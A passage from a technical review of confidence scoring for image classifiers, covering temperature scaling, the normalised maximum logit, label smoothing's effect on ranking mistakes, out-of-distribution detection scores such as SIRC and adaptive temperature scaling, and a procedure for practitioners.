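Galil and colleagues took 523 pretrained classifiers from the public collections torchvision and timm. For each, they fitted T by minimising NLL on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and measured AUROC on the other 45,000. Before scaling, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

Scaling raised AUROC for most of the networks. AUROC tended to rise in networks with a fitted T below 1 and fall in those with a fitted T above 1. The worst families of networks closed most of the gap to the mediocre ones, but the order of the families stayed about the same. But the sign of T − 1 did not predict whether scaling would improve a network's calibration, as measured by ECE.

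Galil and colleagues show the size of these changes only in charts, but Cattelan and Silva list results for 84 ImageNet classifiers from the same two collections. They also tested a second temperature, tuned to minimise AURC. A selection of their AUROC results:

| Network | Unscaled | T fitted for likelihood | T tuned for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 79.15% | 85.20% | 86.31% |
| MNASNet 1.3 | 79.43% | 85.48% | 85.70% |
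| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 77.32% | 81.07% | 86.06% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 82.44% | 85.26% | 86.59% |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 88.51% | 88.50% | 88.55% |
| VGG16 | 86.60% | 86.52% | 86.61% |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.36% | 86.16% | 86.35% |

The temperature fitted for likelihood improved AURC in about 60 of the 84 networks and worsened it in the rest. The gains were much larger than the losses, which were at most about 0.001.

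Temperature scaling raised the AUROC of WideResNet-50-2 by 6.05 points, so at least 6% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer must have changed order. Rabanser's statement in his thesis that temperature scaling "can reorder but rarely does" therefore doesn't hold for this model.

Results for the MNASNet family suggest that a network's design doesn't determine the outcome. The four versions differ in width, and the number in each name gives the width relative to the standard version. Scaling for likelihood changed AUROC by +0.70 points at width 0.5, +4.82 at 0.75, −0.12 at 1.0 and +6.05 at 1.3. A difference in training could explain why the 1.0 version gained nothing while the versions on either side gained a lot, which width can't easily explain.

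### Tuning the temperature for ranking

The temperature that minimises NLL does not necessarily give the best ranking, so Cattelan and Silva tried every T from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on 5,000 held-out images. They tested it on the other 45,000 and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. The best temperature was generally between 0 and 1.

To compare networks with different accuracies, they divided each network's E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking. The result, normalised AURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. Fitting T for likelihood lowered normalised AURC by 0.037 on average, and tuning T for AURC lowered it by 0.058. These averages count all losses, and any gain of 0.01 or less, as zero because an engineer who sees no clear improvement on held-out images can keep the original confidence. The AURC search also includes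 T = 1, so with enough held-out data it can't do worse than no scaling.

Tuning the temperature for AURC improves the ranking but calibrates the model less well than fitting it for likelihood. The average ECE was 0.131 without scaling, 0.030 with the temperature fitted for likelihood and 0.104 with the one tuned for AURC. An engineer who needs both good ranking and good calibration can store two temperatures, one for deciding which inputs to answer and another for reporting probabilities.

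### Why underconfident networks gain

Cattelan and Silva's results linked poor rankings to a lack of very confident predictions, although they had first suspected overconfidence. Networks that gave many images a confidence above 0.999 tended to rank their answers better, and to gain less from tuning, than networks that were rarely so confident. WideResNet-50-2 and EfficientNet-V2-XL, two of the networks that gained most, were underconfident before tuning. Tuning for AURC raised their confidence, sometimes so far that they became overconfident.

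The share of confidences above 0.999 is only a rough sign of underconfidence, because a less accurate network should be certain less often. But accuracy doesn't explain the contrast between VGG16 and WideResNet-50-2. VGG16 classified 72% of images correctly and its ranking had no room for improvement, while WideResNet-50-2 classified 82% correctly and its ranking improved greatly.

Cattelan and Silva describe a kind of underconfidence that a lower T can correct, in which a network gives too much probability to the least likely classes. With 1,000 classes, even tiny probabilities add up. The made-up example below shows how such underconfidence can spoil a ranking.

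| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the runner-up | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Gap to each of the other 998 classes | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Runner-up's term in the softmax sum, T = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Total for the other 998 classes, T = 1 | 0.136 | 0.111 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| Confidence at T = 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.99965 |

The wrong answer has a much closer runner-up, which should lower its confidence. At T = 1, however, the 998 unlikely classes together contribute more to the softmax sum than the runner-up does. Their logits are only 0.2 closer to the top logit for the right answer, but this is enough to give it lower confidence than the wrong one. At T = 0.5, the 998 classes contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the runner-up determines the order and the right answer gets higher confidence.

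EfficientNet-B3 showed the same imbalance at T = 1, where the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the runner-up's weight in the softmax sum. Tuning T for AURC reduced their combined weight to 0.005 times the runner-up's and raised the network's AUROC from 84.24% to 86.73%.

### The normalised maximum logit

The best score in Cattelan and Silva's benchmark does not use the softmax. It subtracts the mean logit z̄ from every logit and then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of them all:

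score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

The denominator is the p-norm of the centred logits. The engineer chooses p, a whole number from 0 to 10, by minimising AURC on held-out images. The best value was 5 or 6 for most of the networks that improved.

A large p makes the denominator depend mostly on the largest logits, as a low temperature does in the softmax. Centring also moves the logits of most unlikely classes close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing once raised to the power p. In the example above, with p = 5, the score is almost exactly 1 for the right answer and 0.989 for the wrong one. Removing the unlikely classes this completely with a softmax takes a very low temperature, which can also remove plausible classes ranked just below the runner-up.

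The score also doesn't depend on the scale of an input's logits. Doubling every logit of one image would raise its softmax confidence but leave this score unchanged. Dividing by the norm therefore works like giving each input its own temperature, whereas temperature scaling uses the same temperature for all inputs.

| Confidence score | Average gain in normalised AURC, 84 networks |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, T fitted for likelihood | 0.037 |
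| Logit margin | 0.055 |
| Maximum softmax probability, T tuned for AURC | 0.058 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.069 |

The normalised maximum logit also needs little data for tuning. With 500 held-out images instead of 5,000, its average gain fell only from 0.069 to 0.067, while the gain from a tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052.

Tuning considerably improved 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, the ordinary softmax confidence was already as good as any method in the benchmark. After tuning, more accurate networks almost always had a better AURC, so engineers rarely had to choose between accuracy and a good ranking of answers by confidence.

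The benefit also lasted when Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores for a ResNet-50 on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, the model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. It could get back to 80.8% by answering only the images it was most confident about. At that accuracy, it could answer 52.3% of images with the unscaled confidence, 55.9% with the tuned temperature and 58.6% with the normalised maximum logit. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, the tuned temperature did not change the share of images the model could answer at 80.8% accuracy, but the normalised maximum logit raised that share from 76.2% to 78.7%.

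### EfficientNet-V2-XL before and after tuning

EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC of the 523 networks even though it classifies 85.6% of ImageNet images correctly. Before tuning, no threshold could give a user an error rate of at most 2% among the answers, because the error rate never fell below 5%. Below a certain coverage, raising the threshold even increased the error rate, because the network's most confident answers were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

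After tuning, the same network could answer 55.3% of images with a 2% error rate, even though its predictions had not changed. ViT-L/16-384, which had the best AUROC of the 523, could answer 61.9% at that error rate without tuning.

| Confidence score for EfficientNet-V2-XL | AUROC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, unscaled | 77.32% | 0.440 |
| Maximum softmax probability, T fitted for likelihood | 81.07% | 0.351 |
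| Maximum softmax probability, T tuned for AURC | 86.06% | 0.196 |
| Logit margin | 86.04% | 0.194 |
| Maximum logit, not normalised | 63.46% | 0.768 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 87.40% | 0.169 |

The normalised maximum logit reduced normalised AURC by about 62%, the largest improvement that Cattelan and Silva highlight. Ordinary calibration reduced it by about a third as much. The temperature tuned for AURC did about as well as the logit margin, which ignores every class except the top two, so nearly all of the benefit of lowering T came from removing the influence of the other 998 classes. Without normalisation, the maximum logit did much worse than the original confidence.

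### How label smoothing weakens the ranking

Label smoothing is one likely reason why accurate networks have such poor rankings. Recipes for training ImageNet classifiers commonly include it because it tends to improve accuracy. With smoothing strength α and K classes, the target for the true class is 1 − α + α/K instead of 1, and the target for every other class is α/K instead of 0.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of label smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of a street scene. They changed only α between training runs and left out techniques such as mixup that also alter the labels.

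Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly when the networks classified every input, but it raised the error rate at lower coverage, and stronger smoothing raised it more. When Xia and colleagues required an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing could classify almost no images. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both misclassified part of a sidewalk as road, but the one trained without smoothing had much lower confidence there.

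Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the training gradient of the largest logit. For ordinary training, this gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and each training step moves the logit in the opposite direction. Changing the targets therefore changes the gradient by

- +α(1 − 1/K) if the predicted class is the true one
- −α/K if it is not

If the prediction has a probability q of being right, the average change is α(q − 1/K). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, this is about 0.095 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.050 for one that is right half the time. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right, which narrows the difference in confidence between reliable and doubtful predictions.

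A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank its answers correctly, because its confidence would be (1 − α)q + α/K, which always rises with q. Xia and colleagues point out that real networks don't fit all inputs equally well, so label smoothing's uneven push can change the ranking.

Smoothed targets also produce the kind of underconfidence that Cattelan and Silva describe. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network that matched this target would have a logit gap of log(9,001), or about 9.1, between the true class and each of the other 999. These gaps are close to those in the made-up example above, where small differences among the unlikely classes made a close second class hard to detect.

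Xia and colleagues found that many of the networks that ranked badly in the two ImageNet benchmarks were trained with label smoothing. Using the normalised maximum logit recovered most of the lost performance. They attribute this to normalisation lowering the score as the maximum logit rises, which offsets label smoothing's tendency to reduce the maximum logit less on doubtful answers.

### Why other studies found no gain

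Rabanser and Papernot note that the conclusions of Zhu and colleagues conflict with those of Galil and colleagues, and argue that the effect depends on the type of calibration. This explains part of the conflict, because the largest losses that Zhu and colleagues reported came from methods that change the training. But both groups also tested temperature scaling, and only one found gains. The choice of networks is a better explanation for that difference, because the type of calibration was the same.

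Zhu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to ordinarily trained networks and tested label smoothing and mixup separately. Most of their networks had older designs that are typically overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were probably above 1. Galil and colleagues used public collections of networks, many trained with recipes designed to maximize accuracy, often including label smoothing.

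The experiments agree where they overlap. Zhu and colleagues tested only one network on ImageNet, a ResNet-18. Cattelan and Silva also tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the temperature fitted for likelihood changed its AURC from 0.1015 to 0.1018. Tuning the temperature for AURC improved it only to 0.1013, so no choice of temperature would have helped this network much.

ConvNeXt is an opposite case that fits the same explanation. Hekler and colleagues found that it was underconfident on ImageNet, and in Cattelan and Silva's results, calibration raised the AUROC of all four versions by 2.4 to 3.2 points.

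The number of classes probably matters too. At T = 1, the classes behind the runner-up can reverse the order of two inputs only if the gaps between their top two logits differ by less than log(K−1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Unlikely classes can therefore disturb the ranking less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. But having many classes doesn't guarantee a gain, since the 26 networks that Cattelan and Silva couldn't improve also had 1,000 classes.

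### How well the gap formula fits these results

The soft-minimum formula explains the direction of the changes if each network has a temperature at which it ranks best. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, that temperature is well below 1, so calibration improves the ranking by lowering T, but doesn't lower it far enough to reach the best ranking. VGG16 already ranks about as well as it can at T = 1, and changing T in either direction makes the ranking worse. Its AUROC was 86.60% without scaling, 86.52% after calibration and 84.76% with the logit margin, which is the limit as T approaches zero. The classes behind the runner-up therefore carry useful information in VGG16, although they mostly add noise in EfficientNet-V2-XL.

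The formula does not explain why networks like VGG16 rank their predictions best near T = 1. Cattelan and Silva suggest that training with NLL leaves little to improve, because the maximum softmax probability would be the ideal score if the softmax gave the true probabilities. But raising T for an overconfident network brings its probabilities closer to the truth on average without improving the ranking.

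The sign of T − 1 also doesn't predict the size of the gain. Calibration gave MNASNet 1.3 6.05 of the 6.27 points of improvement available from changing T, but gave EfficientNet-V2-XL only 3.75 of 8.74. Cattelan and Silva don't list the fitted temperatures, so we can't tell from their results whether networks with a lower calibrating T gain more.

Temperature also can't undo all the damage from label smoothing. If smoothing lowers only an input's largest logit, by d, every gap shrinks by d, and so does the soft minimum at every temperature. Lowering T reduces the noise from unlikely classes but does not reverse this drop. The normalised maximum logit can offset some of it because its denominator varies between inputs, which may be why it outperformed every temperature on most of the networks that gained.

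Label smoothing does not fully explain poor rankings. Galil and colleagues compared seven recipes for training vision transformers, three of which produced networks that ranked exceptionally well. All three used label smoothing with α = 0.1, while one of the four less successful recipes didn't use it. After ruling out other candidates, they were left with batch size, the number of images in each training step, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others.

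The difference could also come from CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and blends the labels in proportion. All four of the less successful recipes in their comparison used it, and none of the successful ones did. Like label smoothing and mixup, CutMix trains a network on targets below 1, so it could cause the same kind of underconfidence. Seven recipes are too few to separate its effect from that of batch size.

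Poor rankings can also arise without any of these techniques. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss and only simple image cropping and flipping, and the normalised maximum logit still improved its ranking.

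## Can one confidence score serve both detection tasks?

One score can serve both tasks if it ranks correct predictions above mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. The maximum softmax probability does this fairly well. Scores designed only to detect unfamiliar inputs are often much worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes. The most promising remedies add information from inside the network to the score.

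### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs rank mistakes

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended their 2023 study of calibration to methods for OOD detection. They tested ODIN, the maximum logit, the energy score and ReAct on misclassification detection. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. ReAct caps unusually large activations near the end of the network before calculating the energy score. The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

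| Network and data | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Energy | ReAct | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 79.45% | 84.72% | 79.86% | 85.00% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 74.70% | 90.47% | 92.16% | 90.60% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 82.02% | 89.21% | 89.93% | 89.57% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.91% | 68.95% | 76.80% | 74.87% | 77.73% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.50% | 81.02% | 85.05% | 85.43% | 85.62% |
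| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.20% | 75.71% | 78.03% | 68.05% | 79.14% |

The four scores did worse than the softmax in all 24 comparisons, by 1 to 18 points. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

Ordinary temperature scaling, with T fitted on validation images, lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points on the same three designs, while ODIN lowered it by 7 to 18 points. ODIN also changes the image, so its temperature may not account for the whole loss.

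Training with unfamiliar images can either harm or improve misclassification detection. Outlier Exposure lowered the ResNet's AUROC slightly, but OpenMix raised it from 90.13% to 92.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.91% to 85.83% on CIFAR-100.

### Why the two tasks need different rules

Even with perfect knowledge of the data, the two tasks call for different decisions. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and rejecting an input costs c. The best rule for mistakes accepts an input when

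maxᵧ P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

For unfamiliar inputs, the best rule compares how common x is among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a share π of all inputs is familiar, and both kinds of error cost the same, it accepts x when

p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classes whose inputs are single numbers that follow bell curves. In a version with made-up numbers, the curves have centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. Unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and make up half of all inputs.

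| Input | Chance of a right answer, if familiar | Density ratio | Chance that the input is familiar and the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 6 | almost 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With c = 0.2, the rule for mistakes rejects the input at 0, where the classifier can only guess, but accepts the input at 6. The rule for unfamiliar inputs does the opposite. The input at 6 is far from both classes but much closer to one of them. Even a classifier that knew the exact class probabilities would therefore be almost certain of its answer there, and calibration on familiar data would not correct this.

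### What a deployed system has to reject

A system in use usually has to reject both kinds of input. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give an accepted mistake a cost of β, an accepted unfamiliar input a cost of 1 − β and a right answer a cost of 0. Let q be the chance that an input is familiar, and η the chance that the answer is right if it is. The expected cost of accepting the input is then

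β × q × (1 − η) + (1 − β) × (1 − q)

When both errors are equally bad, this equals (1 − qη)/2, so the best single score is qη. The last column of the table shows this product, which is lower for both the guess and the distant input than for the reliable answer. The combined task therefore has a single ideal score, but computing it requires estimates of both q and η.

The standard test for OOD detection counts familiar inputs that the model misclassifies as positive cases, so a confidence score can achieve a higher AUROC by ranking them higher. In the earlier example with inputs P, Q, R and U, raising T from 1 to 2 improved the OOD AUROC from 2/3 to 1 only because it moved R, a mistake, above the unfamiliar U. A system that had to reject both R and U would not have benefited, because P and Q already ranked above them. It would have done worse at T = 10, because R also ranked above Q.

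### The softmax across many kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores on six image datasets, using AURC throughout. They tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this whole range. The baselines were the maximum softmax probability and a version that averages 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. At least one of them was best or close to best on every test without new classes.

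For the convolutional networks, the plain maximum softmax probability had a lower (better) AURC than the maximum logit in 10 of the 12 tests without new classes and tied in the other two. When the tests included new classes, the maximum logit had the lower AURC in 8 of 11. The table shows some of these results.

| Test | AURC, maximum softmax probability | AURC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 0.070 | 0.088 |
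| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 0.289 | 0.312 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as new classes | 0.321 | 0.270 |
| Wild animals, ordinary test images | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| Wild animals, with new animals | 0.217 | 0.240 |

In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the network misclassified, to focus on the new classes. These tests therefore don't show how a score handles new classes and misclassifications at once.

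Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax look worse than it is, because it gives different predictions the same confidence. These ties are more common in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. A two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17 times T in 32-bit, compared with 37 times T in 64-bit. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the predictions, and the AUROC for detecting mistakes was 85.85% in 32-bit and 94.90% in 64-bit. They recommend using 64-bit logits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. A temperature above 1 breaks many of these ties, so researchers who use 32-bit numbers could mistake a reduction in rounding errors for a real improvement in ranking.

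### Combining two scores

Xia and Bouganis propose a way to add information about unfamiliarity without losing the softmax's ranking of mistakes. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts from a softmax score such as the maximum softmax probability, s. It adds a second score, r, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. One choice for r is the total size of the activations entering the last layer. Another is the Residual score, which is lower when those activations depart further from the main directions in which they vary on familiar images. With the maximum softmax probability, the combined score is

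score = −(1 − s) × (1 + exp(−(r − a)/σ)), where a = μ − 3σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r on familiar images. The formula multiplies the network's uncertainty, 1 − s, by a factor that grows as r falls.

A familiar image with a confidence of 0.95 and an average r has a factor of 1.05, so its score is about −0.05. An unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.99 and an r six standard deviations below the mean has a factor of 21, so its score is about −0.21 and it ranks below the familiar image. For most familiar images the factor stays close to 1, so their order barely changes. The formula can't lower a confidence that the computer has rounded to exactly 1, because the doubt is then 0.

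Xia and Bouganis tested a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. In the table, correct predictions are the positive cases, and the figures for OOD inputs are averages over nine OOD datasets. ViM is an OOD detector that adds the Residual score to the energy.

| Score | AUROC, mistakes | FPR95, mistakes | AUROC, unfamiliar | FPR95, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.41% | 52.13% | 91.00% | 43.25% |
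| Energy | 82.05% | 69.79% | 92.06% | 35.32% |
| ViM | 80.62% | 78.13% | 92.34% | 38.14% |
| SIRC, with the Residual score | at least 90.2% | 52.10% | 92.56% | 34.98% |

SIRC was slightly better than energy and ViM at detecting unfamiliar inputs and almost equal to the softmax at detecting mistakes. Much of its gain came from images very unlike the training data. On random noise, its FPR95 was 10.97%, against 56.83% for the softmax. It didn't help on classes closely related to the familiar ones, where its AUROC was 85.52%, against 85.59% for the softmax.

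SIRC also performed well when the second score failed. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the Residual score alone did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 38.09%. SIRC still reached 95.52%, close to the softmax's 95.75%.

Which confidence score works best depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive. The network misclassified 19% of familiar images, so it would make about 190 mistakes on 1,000 of them. If AUROC is calculated over mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together, the energy score beats the softmax score only when more than about 1,500 unfamiliar inputs arrive with those 1,000 familiar images. If FPR95 is used instead, the threshold is about 420. These estimates assume that the nine unfamiliar sets are equally common. In tests that used only the four sets most like the familiar images, the energy score never beat the softmax score.

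### Separate temperatures for likely mistakes

Selective scaling uses two temperatures instead of one. Wang, Gong and Wang (2022) developed it in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* for networks that label every pixel of an image. A small second classifier, the selector, classifies each prediction as likely right or likely wrong. Predictions classified as likely wrong get a higher temperature, T₁, and the others get a lower one, T₂. For overconfident networks, T₂ stays at 1. A more accurate selector allows a higher T₁. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (2025) describes the selector as a three-layer network that uses only the logits.

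Wang and colleagues report lower calibration error than other methods on a range of datasets, including images from new settings. Their argument for focusing on mistakes is weaker. They calculated ECE separately for right and wrong predictions and found it much higher for the wrong ones. But this can happen even in a perfectly calibrated network. If the network is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 0.7 confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the right predictions, whose accuracy is 1, and 0.7 for the wrong ones, whose accuracy is 0.

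The selector can still improve the ranking if it detects mistakes that the original confidence misses, but it can make the ranking worse if it often misclassifies correct answers as mistakes.

### Why varying the temperature can reorder far more

With a single T, changing the temperature never changes how a two-class network ranks inputs by confidence. With more classes the ranking can change, but one input always ranks above another if its gaps between the top logit and the others, sorted by size, are all larger than the other input's. Neither limit applies when T varies by input. Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 3 for one input and 2 for another. If the selector predicts that the first input is likely misclassified and assigns it T = 3, its confidence is 0.731, below the second input's 0.881 at T = 1.

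Setting a separate temperature for each input can rank the inputs by confidence in any order. As T rises from near zero, an input's confidence falls smoothly from almost 1 towards 1/K, provided that no other class ties for the largest logit. Every input can therefore reach any confidence between these limits. The rule that sets the temperatures acts as a new confidence score, and the quality of the ranking is limited by the information the rule uses.

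Such a rule also needs more data than fitting a single T does. A selector has to be trained on the network's mistakes, which are rare when the network is accurate. With 5,000 held-out images and an accuracy of 96%, there would be only 200 mistakes to train on. The temperatures should be fitted on examples that weren't used to train the selector, or the selector may look more reliable than it is. Local temperature scaling, which *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* also tests, has to learn even more, because a small network sets a separate temperature for every pixel.

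### A temperature from the network's inner layers

*ATS* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, 2024) presents Adaptive Temperature Scaling, a four-step method that calculates a temperature for each image without using labels or unfamiliar data.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the average activation in each of L layers, counting negative values as zero.
2. For a new image, find the share Fₗ of training images whose average activation in layer l is no higher than its own.
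3. Calculate pₗ = 2 × min(Fₗ, 1 − Fₗ), which is small when the activation is unusually low or unusually high.
4. Combine the layers into one temperature, T(x) = −2 Σₗ log pₗ, and divide the image's logits by it.

Unusual activations raise the temperature, which lowers the confidence. Even for new images from the training distribution, each layer adds 2 to T(x) on average, so 20 layers give an average temperature of about 40. The resulting probabilities are far too flat to be calibrated, and only their ranking is useful.

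At such temperatures, the method ranks inputs roughly by mean gap divided by T(x). It therefore combines the mean gap, which ODIN's high temperature also emphasizes, with new information from the inner layers. The table shows its effect on the maximum softmax probability, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets.

| Network and familiar data | AUROC, unscaled | AUROC, adaptive T | FPR95, unscaled | FPR95, adaptive T |
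|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 96.93% | 55.49% | 14.21% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.07% | 92.25% | 78.46% | 31.21% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.95% | 89.57% | 66.52% | 42.73% |

On CIFAR-100, T(x) used alone as a detection score had an AUROC of 86.67%, well above that of the unscaled softmax. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the inner layers.

The method works best when unfamiliar images have unusual low-level features, as handwritten digits do for a network trained on photographs. But on Places365, a collection of scenes, it lowered the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 75.33% to 71.05%. It also lowered the energy score's AUROC on ImageNet from 85.53% to 79.94%. A likely reason is that dividing the logits by a large number makes the energy depend less on the largest logit.

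Krumpl and colleagues test only OOD detection. Their method may well harm misclassification detection, because at high temperatures a close runner-up class has little effect on the score, and a confusing picture of a familiar class doesn't necessarily have unusual activations.

### Maps that shrink large logits more

Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, look for better calibration without a loss in OOD detection. Their method first fits an ordinary temperature T, then replaces each logit z with

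g(z) = −(1/(aT)) × log(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

The method fits a > 0 and b on the same labelled examples. The slope of g is close to 1/T for logits well below b and approaches 0 for logits well above it. Every gap between logits therefore shrinks at least as much as under temperature scaling, while the order of the classes stays the same. Qian and colleagues call this homogenizing because it moves probability from the more likely classes to the less likely ones. They prove that the resulting entropy is never lower than under temperature scaling and that the top probability is never higher.

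The map also changes how inputs rank. Take T = 2, a = 1 and b = 8, and two inputs with the same gaps:

| Logits | Confidence, temperature scaling | Confidence, new map |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 0.876 | 0.721 |
| 4, 0, −6 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

No single temperature can separate these inputs, but the map lowers the confidence of the one with larger logits. This helps only if misclassified or unfamiliar inputs tend to have larger logits.

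Qian and colleagues tested five networks on CIFAR-100, with 8,000 images for fitting and 2,000 for testing. The new map had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all five networks, and nearly the same AUROC for detecting images of house numbers and classrooms with entropy as the score. A more flexible map, whose slope could exceed 1, calibrated about as well as the new map but was worse at OOD detection. On one network, the more flexible map lowered the entropy of 57.5% of the house-number images.

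Qian and colleagues conclude that homogenizing helps OOD detection, but their main map didn't improve AUROC, even though it raised the entropy of unfamiliar images more than temperature scaling did. Raising entropy helps only if it rises more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. All five networks were overconfident, so the map's effect on an underconfident network is untested.

### A procedure for practitioners

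The best score can differ between calibration and each of the two detection tasks, but one forward pass is enough to compute all the scores. The following procedure chooses each score separately.

1. Store the logits in 64-bit precision, and set aside labelled familiar examples for fitting and others for the final test.
2. Fit T by minimising NLL, and use the scaled probabilities wherever a person or a program needs a probability.
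3. Choose a score for mistakes on held-out right and wrong answers. Candidates include the unscaled and scaled softmax, a softmax with T tuned for AURC, the logit margin and the normalised maximum logit. An ensemble is worth testing if the system can afford to run several networks.
4. Choose a score for unfamiliar inputs on a separate validation set that includes both near and far examples. Use different unfamiliar classes for the final test. If no such examples are available, use a method that doesn't need them, such as the calibrated softmax or SIRC with its standard settings.
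5. Set the thresholds on held-out data. If the system uses two scores and each threshold accepts 95% of right answers, at least 90% of right answers will pass both.
6. Report ECE for the scaled probabilities, AUROC or AURC for mistakes, and AUROC for near and far unfamiliar inputs, each as a separate figure. Include the fitted T and the results at T = 1.

The third step needs less data than retraining would. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) tuned their detectors, including a version of ODIN, on held-out examples of the network's right and wrong answers. Their own score learns which pairs of classes tend to share probability when the network is wrong, and they report that hundreds or a few thousand examples are enough for it.

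The precision of a misclassification detection AUROC depends more on the number of mistakes than on the number of examples. A network that is 95% accurate makes only 50 mistakes on 1,000 images. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 90% on those images has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing two scores on the same images reduces this uncertainty, but a difference of a few tenths of a point would still be a poor reason to replace the ordinary softmax.

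If mistakes and unfamiliar inputs go to the same reviewer, the engineer should also measure AURC on a test set that contains both. The share of unfamiliar inputs is usually unknown, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several shares and see whether the preferred score changes.
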